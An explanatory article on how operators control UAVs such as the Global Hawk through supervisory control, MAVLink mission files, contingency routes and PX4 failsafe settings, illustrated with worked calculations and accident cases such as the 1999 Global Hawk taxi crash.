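# How operators control UAVs through routes, mission files and reporting rules, and who is responsible for the flight

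## What it means to control an aircraft through its mission

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) is an aircraft with no pilot on board. People on the ground direct it over a data link. Some operators use a stick to fly it from moment to moment. Others use mission-level control, in which they write the flight down beforehand as a series of positions and actions, load it into the aircraft's computers, and supervise while the computers carry it out. These operators make many of their decisions, and can make many of their mistakes, in the days before take-off rather than during the flight.

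The US Air Force used two UAVs over Afghanistan in the early 2000s whose crews controlled them in different ways. The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft. A former F-15 pilot told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that pilots from other aircraft feel at home in its cockpit-like ground station, which has a stick, a rudder and the usual switches and lights. The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a surveillance jet that cruises far above airliners. "The airplane flies itself," a major said in the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots make long commute to Global Hawk University*. Discover's *Flying Blind* reported that its early crews had no joysticks, throttles or pedals, and no forward view from the aircraft. A crew member began a flight by clicking a take-off button with a mouse.

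Brigadier General Houston Cantwell moved from the F-16 to the RQ-4D, a NATO derivative of the Global Hawk. *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* (Cantwell, 2021) explains that the RQ-4D holds its airspeed, turns, climbs, descends and lands with little help. But it has no automated awareness of borders, threats, remaining fuel or its own failing systems, so it depends on a person to monitor them.

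### Supervisory control

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control, and the standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) describes a person who divides attention among several displays and occasionally sends a new program to a computer, while the computer continuously and directly controls a physical process. The examples included aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots.

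*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) later defined supervisory control, in the strict sense, as control in which the computer closes the loop itself. This is the detail that matters most for a UAV. An autopilot measures the airspeed, compares it with the target, adjusts the engine or the pitch, and measures again, all without a person. The person sets the starting conditions, monitors, and adjusts the targets from time to time. Sheridan and Hennessy also accept a looser sense, in which the computer only turns a person's commands into detailed control actions and raw data into readable displays.

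Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, teaching (instructing the machine), monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, two military officers, Olson and Wuennenberg, worked out in the early 2000s what each task would mean for a UAV. For a route change, for example, planning means choosing between a new heading and new waypoints (positions, usually with an altitude, that the aircraft is to reach), deciding which display will confirm the change, and checking that the aircraft can navigate accurately enough for the new route. Teaching means entering the new values, which is complicated because an autopilot's functions are linked. In airliners, a change to the horizontal route can also alter the climb or descent, and pilots find it particularly hard to notice when automation has done more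 than they asked.

The operator then monitors the aircraft. Olson and Wuennenberg cite research showing that airline pilots tend to check particular displays just after making an entry, to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. A fault they miss in this first check may be hard to find later.

A highly automated UAV differs most from an airliner in how its operator can intervene. An airline pilot can usually disconnect the autopilot and take the controls, whereas the Global Hawk offers only limited manual control, so its operator intervenes mostly by giving the computers new instructions. Olson and Wuennenberg therefore concluded that if the operator cannot change the rate of descent in time to avoid a collision, the aircraft may need automation that can. The last task is learning, which means using lessons from one flight to plan the next. Operators can learn the right lessons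 only if the displays let them understand why the aircraft behaved as it did.

### Three loops, and where a person enters them

A Predator pilot is also a supervisor under the looser definition. Mary Cummings and her colleagues at MIT took that view in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007), which placed every UAV then in the US defence inventory under some level of supervisory control. The useful question is then how much of the work people keep. To answer it, they divided the work into three nested control loops.

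The innermost of the three control loops is motion, which means keeping the aircraft in stable flight within aerodynamic limits. The next loop is navigation, which means following routes to waypoints, arriving on time, and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop covers the mission and its payload (the sensors or other equipment on board). Someone watches the sensor data and decides what the flight should do next, which takes experience and judgement. The health of the aircraft's systems is monitored alongside all three loops, and a person with other work to do will check it only occasionally.

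Each loop depends on the ones inside it. A stalled aircraft cannot keep to its route, and an aircraft off its route photographs the wrong town. A person flying by hand must therefore attend to flying first, which leaves little attention for navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous Predator crashes to crews who got these priorities wrong.

*An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007), a survey for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), inventoried 15 UAV systems from nine manufacturers and sorted their controls by the quantity that the person commands. These quantities form a chain of cause and effect. Deflecting the ailerons accelerates the aircraft into a roll, and the roll builds up a bank angle. The bank produces a rate of turn, which changes the heading. The heading, together with the wind, determines where the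 aircraft ends up. A person can command the aircraft at various steps in this chain, and automation must then handle all the earlier steps.

Some arithmetic shows how much work this saves. In a steady, level turn,

turn rate = g × tan(bank angle) ÷ speed

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the turn rate comes out in radians per second. Cantwell gives the RQ-4D a speed of 350 knots (180 metres per second) and bank angles under 20 degrees. At 20 degrees of bank the formula yields about 1.1 degrees per second, so a right-angle turn takes some 80 seconds and follows an arc with a radius of about 9 kilometres. That agrees with Cantwell's remark that turns often need a radius of more than five miles. Someone who commands bank angle has to start the turn, wait out most of those 80 seconds, level the wings at the right moment and correct for wind. Someone who commands heading enters one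 number. With a waypoint, the autopilot works out the heading as well.

| What the person commands | What the automation handles | Loop in which the person works | Examples in Williams's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces | Little or nothing | Motion | Hunter and Pioneer, at take-off and landing only |
| Bank angle and vertical speed | Roll and pitch, within safe limits | Motion | Predator, by joystick; Global Hawk, on screen |
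| Heading and altitude | Bank, turn and climb as well | The border of motion and navigation | Global Hawk, on screen |
| Waypoints | Steering from one position to the next | Navigation, usually in advance | All 15 systems |

The table shows that the ways of controlling the two aircraft overlap. The Predator's joystick commands a bank angle or a rate of climb, and automation moves the control surfaces. The Predator can also follow waypoints, and a Global Hawk crew can command a bank angle by mouse. Williams concluded that the control device matters less than the level of the command. The Global Hawk differs in that its crew normally gives the highest-level commands.

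A person who can command only an altitude does not have to fly the aircraft there, but cannot choose how fast it climbs. Williams doubted that waypoints alone would be quick enough when an air traffic controller orders a turn or other traffic gets in the way, and expected UAVs to need some lower level of control too. Some evidence comes from a 1991 airliner study that Williams describes, in which crews in two types of aircraft had to change their flight plan in the air. Both did it safely, but the crews of the more automated MD-88 took longer than those of the older DC-9, talked twice as much during the abnormal period and reported a significantly higher workload. The DC-9 crews switched to hand flying, while the MD-88 crews had to choose among several levels of automation, and the more complicated entries sometimes led to errors.

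In mission-level control, people accept this drawback and leave the inner two loops to the autopilot, which keeps the aircraft stable and steers it along the route. People still decide where the route goes, but mainly before the flight, when they write the mission file. This file stores the waypoints, actions, limits and emergency routes that the aircraft executes. During the flight, they work mostly in the outer loop and monitor the other two.

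Old briefing notes in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists describe automatic flight and two ways for people to intervene from a control station. In automatic flight, the aircraft follows the stored program. In directed flight, an operator sends a command such as hold, climb or return to base, which takes precedence over the program. Manual flight takes precedence over both. A command that suspends part of the mission file is an override. If the flight goes as planned and no override is needed, according to the notes, "no commands will ever be sent to the aircraft."

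### Levels of automation, consent and exception

The loops show where a person works, but not how much say the person has over any one decision. To describe that, researchers commonly use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the complete set of options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a selection. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if a person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards the computer decides and acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person.

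Two arrangements from the middle of the scale recur throughout UAV operation. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for a person's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Some writers define management by exception more broadly. In the definition Olson and Wuennenberg take from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, the person may also step in after the action has begun.

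If an aircraft is on a collision course, under management by consent it turns only after the operator approves. The operator needs enough information and time to make a real decision, which research cited by Olson and Wuennenberg suggests is hard under time pressure. Under management by exception, the aircraft turns unless someone objects. The operator no longer has to approve every manoeuvre, but must recognise what the automation is about to do, work out why, and have a way to stop it. Which arrangement works better depends on the task and the workload. Some experiments with several UAVs per person have favoured consent, and others have favoured exception.

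A system can give an operator formal power to stop an action under conditions that make the operator unlikely to stop it. During the Iraq war, for example, a US Army Patriot missile system that fired unless its operators intervened shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto each engagement. Cummings and colleagues report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training on a very complex system. They also see evidence of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it. Operating a Patriot battery is very different from flying a surveillance UAV, and its operators had far less time to decide than UAV crews usually have.

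Ordinary waypoint flying is what Billings calls management by delegation, a category separate from both of these arrangements. A person gives specific instructions, and the automation follows them unless it is unable to. Whoever wrote the route approved every turn in advance, so nobody approves each one during the flight.

The main objection to the ten-level scale is that one number cannot describe a whole aircraft. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the scale but applied it separately to four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On the RQ-4D, which of these functions are automatic depends on the situation. On the approach to land, all four are. The aircraft checks its own navigation data, approach angle and fuel balance, and breaks off the landing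 by itself if something looks wrong, although the pilot can block the manoeuvre beforehand, for example when climbing away would take the aircraft back into icing. Near a border, by contrast, a person has to notice the border and decide to turn, and only the turn itself is automatic.

Cummings and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared experiments on UAV control. They assigned each study a separate level for each of the three loops, sometimes had to give a range, and warned that the scores were approximate. The scale works well for a single decision in a single loop, but readers can learn very little about who decides what from a "level 6" rating for an entire UAV.

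### The people involved

So far the supervisor has been one person, but on a Global Hawk several people share the work. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures*, the US Air Force manual reissued on 2 April 2026, sets out their duties.

Mission planners build the mission file, which the manual calls a mission plan. They lay out the approaches, check that the route clears obstacles and review the plans every year. The operator supervises the aircraft in flight from the ground station, and on the RQ-4 is always a qualified pilot. A second crew member, the sensor operator, plans what the aircraft will collect, runs the sensors and helps the pilot with checklists. The minimum crew is one pilot, because a sensor operator is required only when the sensors need attention or the pilot in command asks for one.

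The pilot in command has final authority over the flight and is responsible for its safety, and under the Air Force manual this holds regardless of rank. Command passes from one pilot to another during a mission. One ground station handles take-off and landing and another handles most of the mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* fact sheet. On departure, the launch pilot remains in command until the crews complete a handoff checklist. Command also changes as pilots rotate through the cockpit on long flights, since even an early Global Hawk could stay up for 36 hours. A squadron operations centre supports whoever is flying, with a supervisor and another pilot who monitors the mission.

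Commanders, who rank above the crew, issue local rules, grant certain exemptions and make sure crews get time to prepare. Unit leadership also approves each mission plan for flight and posts it to a list for use worldwide. Crews must check that they are flying an approved version.

Sheridan's five tasks are spread over people who may never meet. A planner does much of the planning and instructing, perhaps months ahead, and an officer approves the result. The operator who monitors the flight may take over the aircraft when it is already halfway along its route. Air Combat Command nevertheless makes the pilot in command "ultimately responsible" for ensuring that all planning materials are current, in addition to the legal duties that come with final authority over a flight. A pilot can confirm that a file is the approved version, and has some hours before most missions to study it. It is harder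 to settle whether that is enough to make the pilot answerable for a bad instruction in the file, because the pilot may have written none of the instructions.

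## Writing the route and the mission file

A mission file contains a numbered list of instructions, which the autopilot follows in order. Few military formats are public, but many small civilian UAVs use MAVLink, an open standard for messages between aircraft and ground stations. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* specifies what an aircraft can store and how a ground station sends it.

The stored route differs from the flight plan that a pilot files with air traffic control. NASA's *Mission Planning Requirements Document* (2005), part of a project to bring large UAVs into ordinary American airspace, treats flight planning as one part of mission planning. A filed flight plan covers the route, timing, fuel and alternate airports, but not the instructions for cameras and other equipment. A mission file must also include those instructions if the aircraft is to carry them out by itself. MAVLink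 confusingly calls the stored route a "flight plan".

### What the file contains

An aircraft that uses MAVLink can hold three kinds of plan. The flight plan contains the route and the actions along it. The geofence plan contains boundaries the aircraft must not cross, and the safe-point plan lists places it can go in an emergency. The aircraft stores these plans separately, and a ground station uploads them one at a time. Someone who moves a survey to a different field therefore has to replace the geofence and the safe points as well as the route.

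An operator can easily leave out the geofence or the safe points. MAVLink's *File Formats* describes an older plain-text file that many ground stations still accept but that has no room for either. *Plan File Format*, from the documentation for the ground-station program QGroundControl, describes a newer file that holds the mission, the geofence and the safe points. The newer file must have a geofence section, but the list of boundaries in that section can be empty, so a file can be valid without fencing anything off.

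Each instruction in a plan is called an item. An item has a sequence number, starting from 0, and a command number that identifies what the aircraft should do. Up to seven parameters supply the details. For a command that moves the aircraft, the last three parameters are latitude, longitude and height, while the meaning of the other four depends on the command. The coordinate frame field sets the level from which the autopilot measures the height, and another field sets whether the aircraft continues to the next item automatically.

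A flight plan can contain three kinds of commands. Those beginning with NAV move the aircraft, for example by flying it to a waypoint or landing it. Those beginning with DO take effect immediately, for example to change the aircraft's speed. Those beginning with CONDITION delay the next command until something has happened, such as a set time passing.

MAVLink transmits latitude and longitude as whole numbers in ten-millionths of a degree, so 50 degrees north becomes 500,000,000. One unit of latitude is about 1.1 centimetres on the ground. A 32-bit floating-point number would have steps of about 40 centimetres at 50 degrees north.

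### A survey in nine items

Suppose a small, unarmed quadcopter has to photograph the edges of a field 400 metres by 300 metres. It takes off from the south-west corner, climbs to 60 metres, follows the boundary at 10 metres per second with a photograph every 20 metres, and lands where it started. The flight plan needs nine items.

| Item | Command | Position, in metres from launch | Height above launch | Setting | Time on this leg |
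|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NAV_TAKEOFF | 0 east, 0 north | 60 m | | |
| 1 | DO_CHANGE_SPEED | | | 10 m/s | |
| 2 | DO_SET_CAM_TRIGG_DIST | | | One photograph every 20 m | |
| 3 | NAV_WAYPOINT | 400 east, 0 north | 60 m | | 40 s |
| 4 | NAV_WAYPOINT | 400 east, 300 north | 60 m | | 30 s |
| 5 | NAV_WAYPOINT | 0 east, 300 north | 60 m | | 40 s |
| 6 | NAV_WAYPOINT | 0 east, 0 north | 60 m | | 30 s |
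| 7 | DO_SET_CAM_TRIGG_DIST | | | 0 (stop) | |
| 8 | NAV_LAND | 0 east, 0 north | 0 m | | |

The perimeter is 2 × (400 + 300) = 1,400 metres, which takes 140 seconds at 10 metres per second and yields about 70 photographs. The whole flight takes longer because the quadcopter must also climb, slow down for the corners and descend, so 140 seconds is too low a figure for checking whether the battery will last.

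The quadcopter could photograph the whole field by flying parallel lines 50 metres apart. Seven 400-metre lines and six short connecting legs total 3,100 metres, take 310 seconds and need 14 waypoints. Planners rarely enter that many by hand. Ground-station software can generate a survey pattern from an area on the map, which saves work but also means the software sets values that nobody typed.

Auterion's *Waypoint Missions*, a guide to one current ground station, shows how to build a simple route. The user first clears any existing mission, then checks that the starting altitude is high enough to avoid obstacles on the way to the first waypoint. The user adds waypoints by clicking on the map, and can then adjust each waypoint's height and set the camera. The user can also choose whether the aircraft hovers, lands where it is or returns to its launch point at the end of the mission.

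In the plain-text format each item becomes one line of numbers. If the launch point is at 50 degrees north and 8 degrees east, item 4, the field's north-east corner, looks like this:

`4  0  3  16  0  0  0  0  50.0026971  8.0055791  60  1`

The line begins with the item's sequence number, 4. The 0 after it means this is not the current item. The 3 is the coordinate frame, and 16 is the command number for a waypoint. Four unused parameters follow, then latitude, longitude and a height of 60 metres. The final 1 sets the autopilot to continue automatically.

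### How the file reaches the aircraft

NASA noted that some UAVs receive their mission before take-off and others over the data link during the flight. A radio link can lose messages, so MAVLink requires the receiving aircraft to request each mission item.

The ground station first sends the number of items, which is nine for the survey. The aircraft requests item 0, and the ground station sends it. They repeat this exchange up to item 8, and then the aircraft sends an acknowledgement that it has accepted the plan. If no message goes missing, the upload takes 20 messages: one count, nine requests, nine items and one acknowledgement.

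Both sides run a timer while waiting for a reply. The recommended MAVLink timeout for a plan item is 250 milliseconds, after which the aircraft repeats the request, up to five times. An aircraft that receives nothing therefore gives up after about one and a half seconds. If an item arrives out of order, the aircraft discards it and requests the right one again. More serious problems, such as a lack of storage space, end the upload with an error code.

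An aircraft must keep its old mission until it has received and accepted the whole new one. This rule prevents it from flying half a route, but after a failed upload the aircraft still holds the complete old mission, which it could fly instead of the new one.

To detect that, an aircraft can generate an identifier for each plan it stores. It sends the identifier with the acknowledgement and then keeps broadcasting it. The ground station compares the identifier with the one it saved, and a mismatch means that the plan on board is not the one the operator expects. A zero means either that the autopilot does not support the feature or that the aircraft has no plan.

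NATO's standard STANAG 4586 lets a military operator send routes to different aircraft from one ground station, even when every manufacturer supplies its own station and message format. The standard defines common messages for commanding UAVs and receiving their data. A software module for each type of aircraft translates between these messages and the aircraft's own format.

Different aircraft may fly the same instruction differently. A multicopter given a MAVLink item to hold at a position stops there and hovers. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it circles the position at a radius stored in the item.

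### A valid number below the ground

The upload procedure protects the numbers in a file from loss and disorder. It cannot establish that they describe a sensible flight.

Suppose that the survey's launch site is 200 metres above sea level. The planner wants the quadcopter 60 metres above the launch site, which is 260 metres above sea level. Parrot, a French drone manufacturer, explains the relevant codes in its developer guide. Frame 3 measures height from the take-off point, and frame 0 measures it from mean sea level. With one wrong digit, the line for item 4 becomes:

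`4  0  0  16  0  0  0  0  50.0026971  8.0055791  60  1`

The waypoint is now 60 metres above sea level, which is 140 metres below the launch site. Frame 0 is a valid setting and 60 metres is an ordinary height, so neither looks wrong. If the launch site were at sea level, the mistake would have no effect, so a planner who worked only near the coast could use the wrong frame for years without noticing.

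A ground station can catch this error only by comparing the height with information from outside the file. Auterion tells users to check an indicator that compares their waypoints with terrain data and shows whether any are below ground. Limiting the values allowed in the height field would not help much, because a range wide enough for flights from the coast would also allow the mistaken 60.

If the planner makes the reverse mistake, entering 260 metres as a height above sea level but leaving the frame set to height above launch, the quadcopter climbs to more than four times its intended height. This is perhaps harder to notice than a crash, but the photographs are less detailed and the quadcopter may encounter other aircraft.

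Even in the correct frame, a waypoint may not clear the ground. If the far corner of the field is 70 metres higher than the launch site, a waypoint there set to 60 metres above launch is underground. MAVLink has a separate frame for heights above the terrain.

Similar errors can affect positions. In the plain-text format described by MAVLink, latitude comes before longitude, but Parrot labels the same two columns in the opposite order. A planner who mixed up the two conventions would move the survey from 50 degrees north, 8 degrees east, in Germany, to 8 degrees north, 50 degrees east, near the coast of Somalia, and both pairs are valid coordinates. Older frame codes also cause errors because they expect ordinary decimal degrees. If software puts decimal degrees into the newer whole-number fields, it rounds them to the nearest degree, which can shift a latitude by more than 50 kilometres.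 In practice, many systems interpret the value differently, so MAVLink advises developers to test their own.

### Room to turn

A route drawn on a map has sharp corners. A quadcopter can come close to flying them by slowing down or stopping, but an aeroplane has to follow a curve, so the planner must leave room for the turn.

An aeroplane turns by banking, which tilts the lift from its wings so that part of it pulls the aircraft around the curve. Dividing the aircraft's speed by the turn rate, from the formula given earlier, yields the radius of the turn:

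R = v² ÷ (g × tan φ)

where R is the radius of the turn, v is the speed through the air, φ is the bank angle and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The radius grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that flies twice as fast needs four times the radius at the same bank.

To join the next leg smoothly, an aircraft must start turning at a distance of R × tan(θ ÷ 2) before the waypoint, where R is the turn radius and θ is the change of direction. For a right-angle turn, that distance equals the radius. A leg between two right-angle turns must therefore be at least twice as long as the radius, or the second turn has to begin before the first has ended.

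The table applies these formulas to the Predator, the RQ-4D and a small fixed-wing survey aircraft. The Predator's cruising speed of 70 knots comes from *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), an early accident review for the FAA.

| Aircraft and speed | Bank angle | Turn radius | Shortest leg between two right-angle turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small survey aircraft, 10 m/s | 20° | 28 m | 56 m |
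| Predator, 70 knots | 20° | 360 m | 730 m |
| RQ-4D, 350 knots | 20° | 9.1 km | 18 km |
| RQ-4D, 350 knots | 10° | 19 km | 37 km |

The small aircraft could fly around the 400-by-300-metre field, rounding the corners. A Predator could not, because each side is shorter than the 730 metres it needs. The RQ-4D would need legs of at least 18 kilometres, and longer ones for sharper turns. It must start a 120-degree turn nearly 16 kilometres before the waypoint.

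An early turn also cuts the corner. In a right-angle turn at 20 degrees of bank, the RQ-4D passes almost 4 kilometres inside the waypoint. If the waypoint was there to keep the aircraft away from a town or a missile site, the aircraft may fly closer to that place than the straight lines on the map. An aircraft that flies over the waypoint before turning swings wide of the next leg instead.

Near a border, the planner has to allow for delay as well as the turn itself. Cantwell warns that switching data links can take precious time, while the aircraft continues on its last instruction. If an RQ-4D is flying straight towards a border at 350 knots and the pilot's command to turn takes 30 seconds to reach it, the aircraft travels 5.4 kilometres before it starts turning. At a 20-degree bank, it needs another 9.1 kilometres to turn parallel to the border, and a 50-knot tailwind adds almost 3 kilometres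 more. The pilot therefore has to decide to turn at least 17 kilometres from the border to avoid crossing it. The real distance is greater because the aircraft normally banks less than 20 degrees.

A planner can remove much of this risk by choosing which way the aircraft turns. An aircraft patrolling parallel to a border has to reverse course at each end. A half-circle towards the border brings it 18 kilometres closer, while a turn in the other direction takes it farther away. Changing the direction may only require moving one or two waypoints, but someone has to notice the problem before the flight.

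### Stitched and unstitched waypoints

A Global Hawk's mission file covers taxiing, takeoff and landing as well as the route in the air, because the aircraft does all of these by following stored instructions. Planners must therefore write down nearly everything that a crew on board would do. According to the Air Force accident report that Williams quotes, around 1999 negotiations over the route and targets could begin 270 days before a flight, and mission planners became involved about 90 days before it. Once the targets were settled, writing and validating the plan took three to five weeks.

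The designers expected the aircraft to follow this plan closely. One operator recalled that people were meant to use it like a "wind-up toy", according to *Innovative Development*, a RAND Corporation history of the test programme. The Air Force squadron that helped test the aircraft wanted more flexibility, and its operators learned to "trick" it into photographing targets not in the plan.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* explains that the Global Hawk's software follows "stitched" waypoints automatically, but follows "unstitched" waypoints in the mission file only if a pilot selects them. A planner might stitch together the normal route and the emergency routes that the aircraft must be able to fly on its own, and leave an extra airfield unstitched as an option for the pilot.

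The distinction matters most if the data link fails, because the aircraft can follow a stitched route to an airfield without help from the ground, but a pilot needs a working link to select an unstitched one. If an airfield is missing from the file, the pilot would have to land there manually, and the investigators of the 2018 crash noted that Global Hawk pilots do not learn how to do that.

The current Air Combat Command manual limits which airfields planners can include in the mission file. Planners may use an airfield for stitched navigation only with approval from the proper authority, and they must leave unapproved airfields out of the file. The manual counts even an unstitched airfield as one the aircraft may use, so leaving an airfield unstitched does not remove the need for approval.

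Waypoints on the ground must be more precise than those in the air. Planners can take runway coordinates from approved databases, but for taxiways, according to the manual, they should get GPS coordinates from the airfield manager or survey the site. The minimum taxiway width is 75 feet (about 23 metres), so a 12-metre error at one waypoint could take the nose wheel from the middle of the taxiway off its edge. Where practical, the plan should include enough taxi waypoints at diversion and emergency airfields for the aircraft to clear the runway after a powered landing.

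### 155 knots on the ground

The Global Hawk programme's 41st flight, on 6 December 1999 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, showed how much damage one stored value could do. According to *Innovative Development*, the third Global Hawk had trouble controlling the temperature of its electronics compartment during the flight. It received a command to return early, which put it into a contingency mode. Other traffic at Edwards then forced the crew to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing.

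The aircraft landed normally. Liang (2000), citing the accident board's findings, reported in *Air Force* that it had come to a full stop when it suddenly accelerated. The crew had commanded it to taxi without knowing that the mission file set a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 km/h) at that waypoint. The aircraft was going too fast to make a turn and left the runway. Its nose gear collapsed, and it stopped with its nose in the desert sand.

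The turn formula, with a small change, shows how unsuitable the value was. On the ground, the tyres must supply the sideways force that tilted lift provides in the air. If they could supply a force equal to half the aircraft's weight, the turn radius would be about 1.3 kilometres at 155 knots and little more than 5 metres at 10 knots.

Williams attributes the 155-knot value to a bug in the automated mission-planning software, not to a choice by the planners. *Innovative Development* adds that the stored plan had the aircraft accelerating and turning right, as it would after take-off. If so, 155 knots was a reasonable speed assigned to the wrong part of the flight. A single speed limit for the whole file would not have caught the error, because the aircraft flies faster than that on every mission. The software would have needed a separate limit for waypoints on the ground, just as the survey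 software needs terrain data to detect that 60 metres is too low.

People might have caught the value in two places. The planning team had not validated the taxi commands for this contingency, although the aircraft could use them, and the crew at Edwards did not know what speed they were about to command. Williams concluded that a crew should be able to see an aircraft's intended speed when they order it to taxi.

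The people preparing these missions were also overworked. Test personnel were often planning five or more exercises at once, and preparing a single flight could take weeks or months. They had to use an Air Force planning system that was not designed for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. When the contractors bid for the test phase, they knew the planning tools would need much more money before regular use, but the programme chose to postpone that spending. After the accident, members of the test squadron said they had expected mission planning to break down.

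Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at $5.3 million, including damage to the sensors. Test flights stopped for about three months. The programme had already lost one set of optical and infrared cameras in a crash that March and lost another in the taxi accident, so it finished its demonstrations without representative images from those cameras. The Air Force's flight test centre, which no longer believed it could guarantee safety under the existing arrangement, took charge of the tests in February 2000. The programme also changed its procedures for validating mission plans.

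## Planning for lost links and emergencies

An operator can correct a bad waypoint during flight only while the data link works. If the data connection between ground station and aircraft fails, which is called lost link, the aircraft follows only the instructions already stored in it. Cantwell advises pilots to assume that the link will fail, probably at the worst moment, and to know throughout the flight what the aircraft would do next without their input.

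On 20 August 2011, an operator lost every data link with an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk that relays communications, as it flew over Afghanistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, the operator followed the proper procedures but never regained contact. The aircraft crashed, and investigators could not establish a clear cause.

Planners prepare for failures by storing contingency routes for the aircraft to follow when specific failures occur. Air Combat Command lists four kinds for the RQ-4. C-1 covers lost communications, C-2 a return to base, C-3 a major emergency such as engine failure, and C-4 an abandoned landing. The aircraft's software can select any of these routes without pilot input if planners have linked them into the mission file.

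A failure can happen anywhere, so planners have to consider every part of the route. If a mission file has 200 waypoints and planners allow for three kinds of failure, they have 600 combinations to consider, although many can share a contingency route. Crews seldom fly contingency routes, so they have few chances to find mistakes in them. The Global Hawk that left the runway at Edwards in 1999 was following a contingency plan.

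### From holding to crashing

The mildest reaction to a lost link is to hold by circling or hovering in one place. An interruption may last only seconds, and holding keeps the aircraft where people expect it to be. Cantwell describes a common arrangement in which the aircraft flies to a holding area chosen in advance and waits for the link to return. While waiting, it uses fuel and cannot react if a storm or a new anti-aircraft missile threatens the area.

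The aircraft can also continue its mission. This makes sense if the rest of the route is safe without supervision, or if a change of plan would add risk. For example, an aircraft about to land should usually land. But nobody can correct the route if conditions change.

If the link stays down, most planners will want the aircraft to return to base, where it has a prepared approach and people waiting. Low fuel or a weak battery is another common reason to return, if the aircraft can still reach the base.

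When a UAV cannot land at its base, it can divert to another airfield. Air Combat Command distinguishes divert airfields, which crews typically use because of bad weather, from emergency airfields, which are only for flights that cannot safely reach a primary or divert airfield. Every RQ-4 mission plan for Grand Forks in North Dakota must include powered approaches to Beale and Edwards in California. At remote islands, where there may be no other airfield within reach, the aircraft can instead carry enough fuel to hold for two hours before landing.

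A small multicopter can land wherever it is. This suits a nearly empty battery, but the place below may be a road or a lake. The last resort is to crash the aircraft in a chosen place, sacrificing it to protect people on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Predator whose engine failed over Afghanistan because of a faulty ignition cable. The crew couldn't restart it or glide back to base, so they steered the aircraft into an unpopulated mountainside. They could choose the crash site during the flight because their link still worked, but a planner has to choose one beforehand for a flight without a link.

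Planners often combine these reactions. After a lost link, the aircraft is usually still working properly and has time to hold for a while and then return. An engine failure leaves no time to hold. If the aircraft can no longer determine its position, it may be unable to return.

### Failsafe settings on a small UAV

A failsafe is an automatic reaction to a fault. PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilot programs for small UAVs, and their public documentation shows the choices a planner has to make.

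PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible reactions by severity: do nothing, warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. Termination shuts down the flight controllers and sets the outputs to stored positions, which might release a parachute. If two faults trigger different reactions, the aircraft takes the more severe one. It usually holds first for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice the problem and override the failsafe, an arrangement known as management by exception.

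The table gives settings for the quadcopter that surveyed the 400-by-300-metre field in the previous section. The setting names come from PX4, but the values are only examples.

| Setting | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| COM_DL_LOSS_T | 10 seconds | Time without a ground-station connection before the failsafe starts |
| COM_FAIL_ACT_T | 5 seconds | Time in hold before the main reaction |
| NAV_DLL_ACT | Return | Main reaction to a lost link |
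| BAT_CRIT_THR | 20% | Battery level at which the quadcopter returns |
| BAT_EMERGEN_THR | 10% | Battery level at which it lands immediately |
| COM_LOW_BAT_ACT | 3 | Turns on both battery reactions, and an earlier return when the quadcopter is far away |
| GF_ACTION | Return | Reaction to crossing the geofence |

If the link fails during the survey, the quadcopter flies on for 10 seconds, covering 100 metres of its route, and then hovers for 5 seconds. It is never more than 500 metres from its launch point, so the flight home takes at most 50 seconds, plus the landing. A direct route home from the far corner crosses the middle of the field, which the survey avoids, so the planner has to set a return height that clears any trees or pylons there.

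A fixed battery threshold for returning home can fail if the quadcopter is too far away. Assume that a full battery lasts 20 minutes and that landing takes one minute. At 20%, the quadcopter has four minutes left, which is more than enough to fly home from 500 metres away and land. From 5 kilometres away, it would need more than nine minutes, or 47% of the battery. If it turned back at 20%, it would run out of power less than halfway home.

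PX4's distance-aware return solves this by comparing the remaining flight time with the time needed to get back. With many batteries, however, PX4 can estimate the remaining flight time only if the user has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default (−1). Without an estimate, the distance-aware return never starts, even if a planner has selected it, and PX4 gives no warning.

The geofence has a similar weakness, because its failsafe starts only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary. Version 2.0 of PX4 adds a second boundary inside the first, and the gap between them must leave enough room to stop. A multicopter's stopping distance is v² ÷ (2a), where v is its top speed and a is its braking deceleration. At 10 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, that is about 17 metres, without allowing for wind or position errors. An aeroplane needs a gap at least as wide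 as the radius of its holding circle.

Loss of GPS rules out some of the other reactions, since an aircraft cannot fly home without a position estimate. In automatic flight, PX4 tries to return the aircraft, lands it if it cannot return, and only descends if it cannot do either. Before descending, an aeroplane circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case its position estimate recovers.

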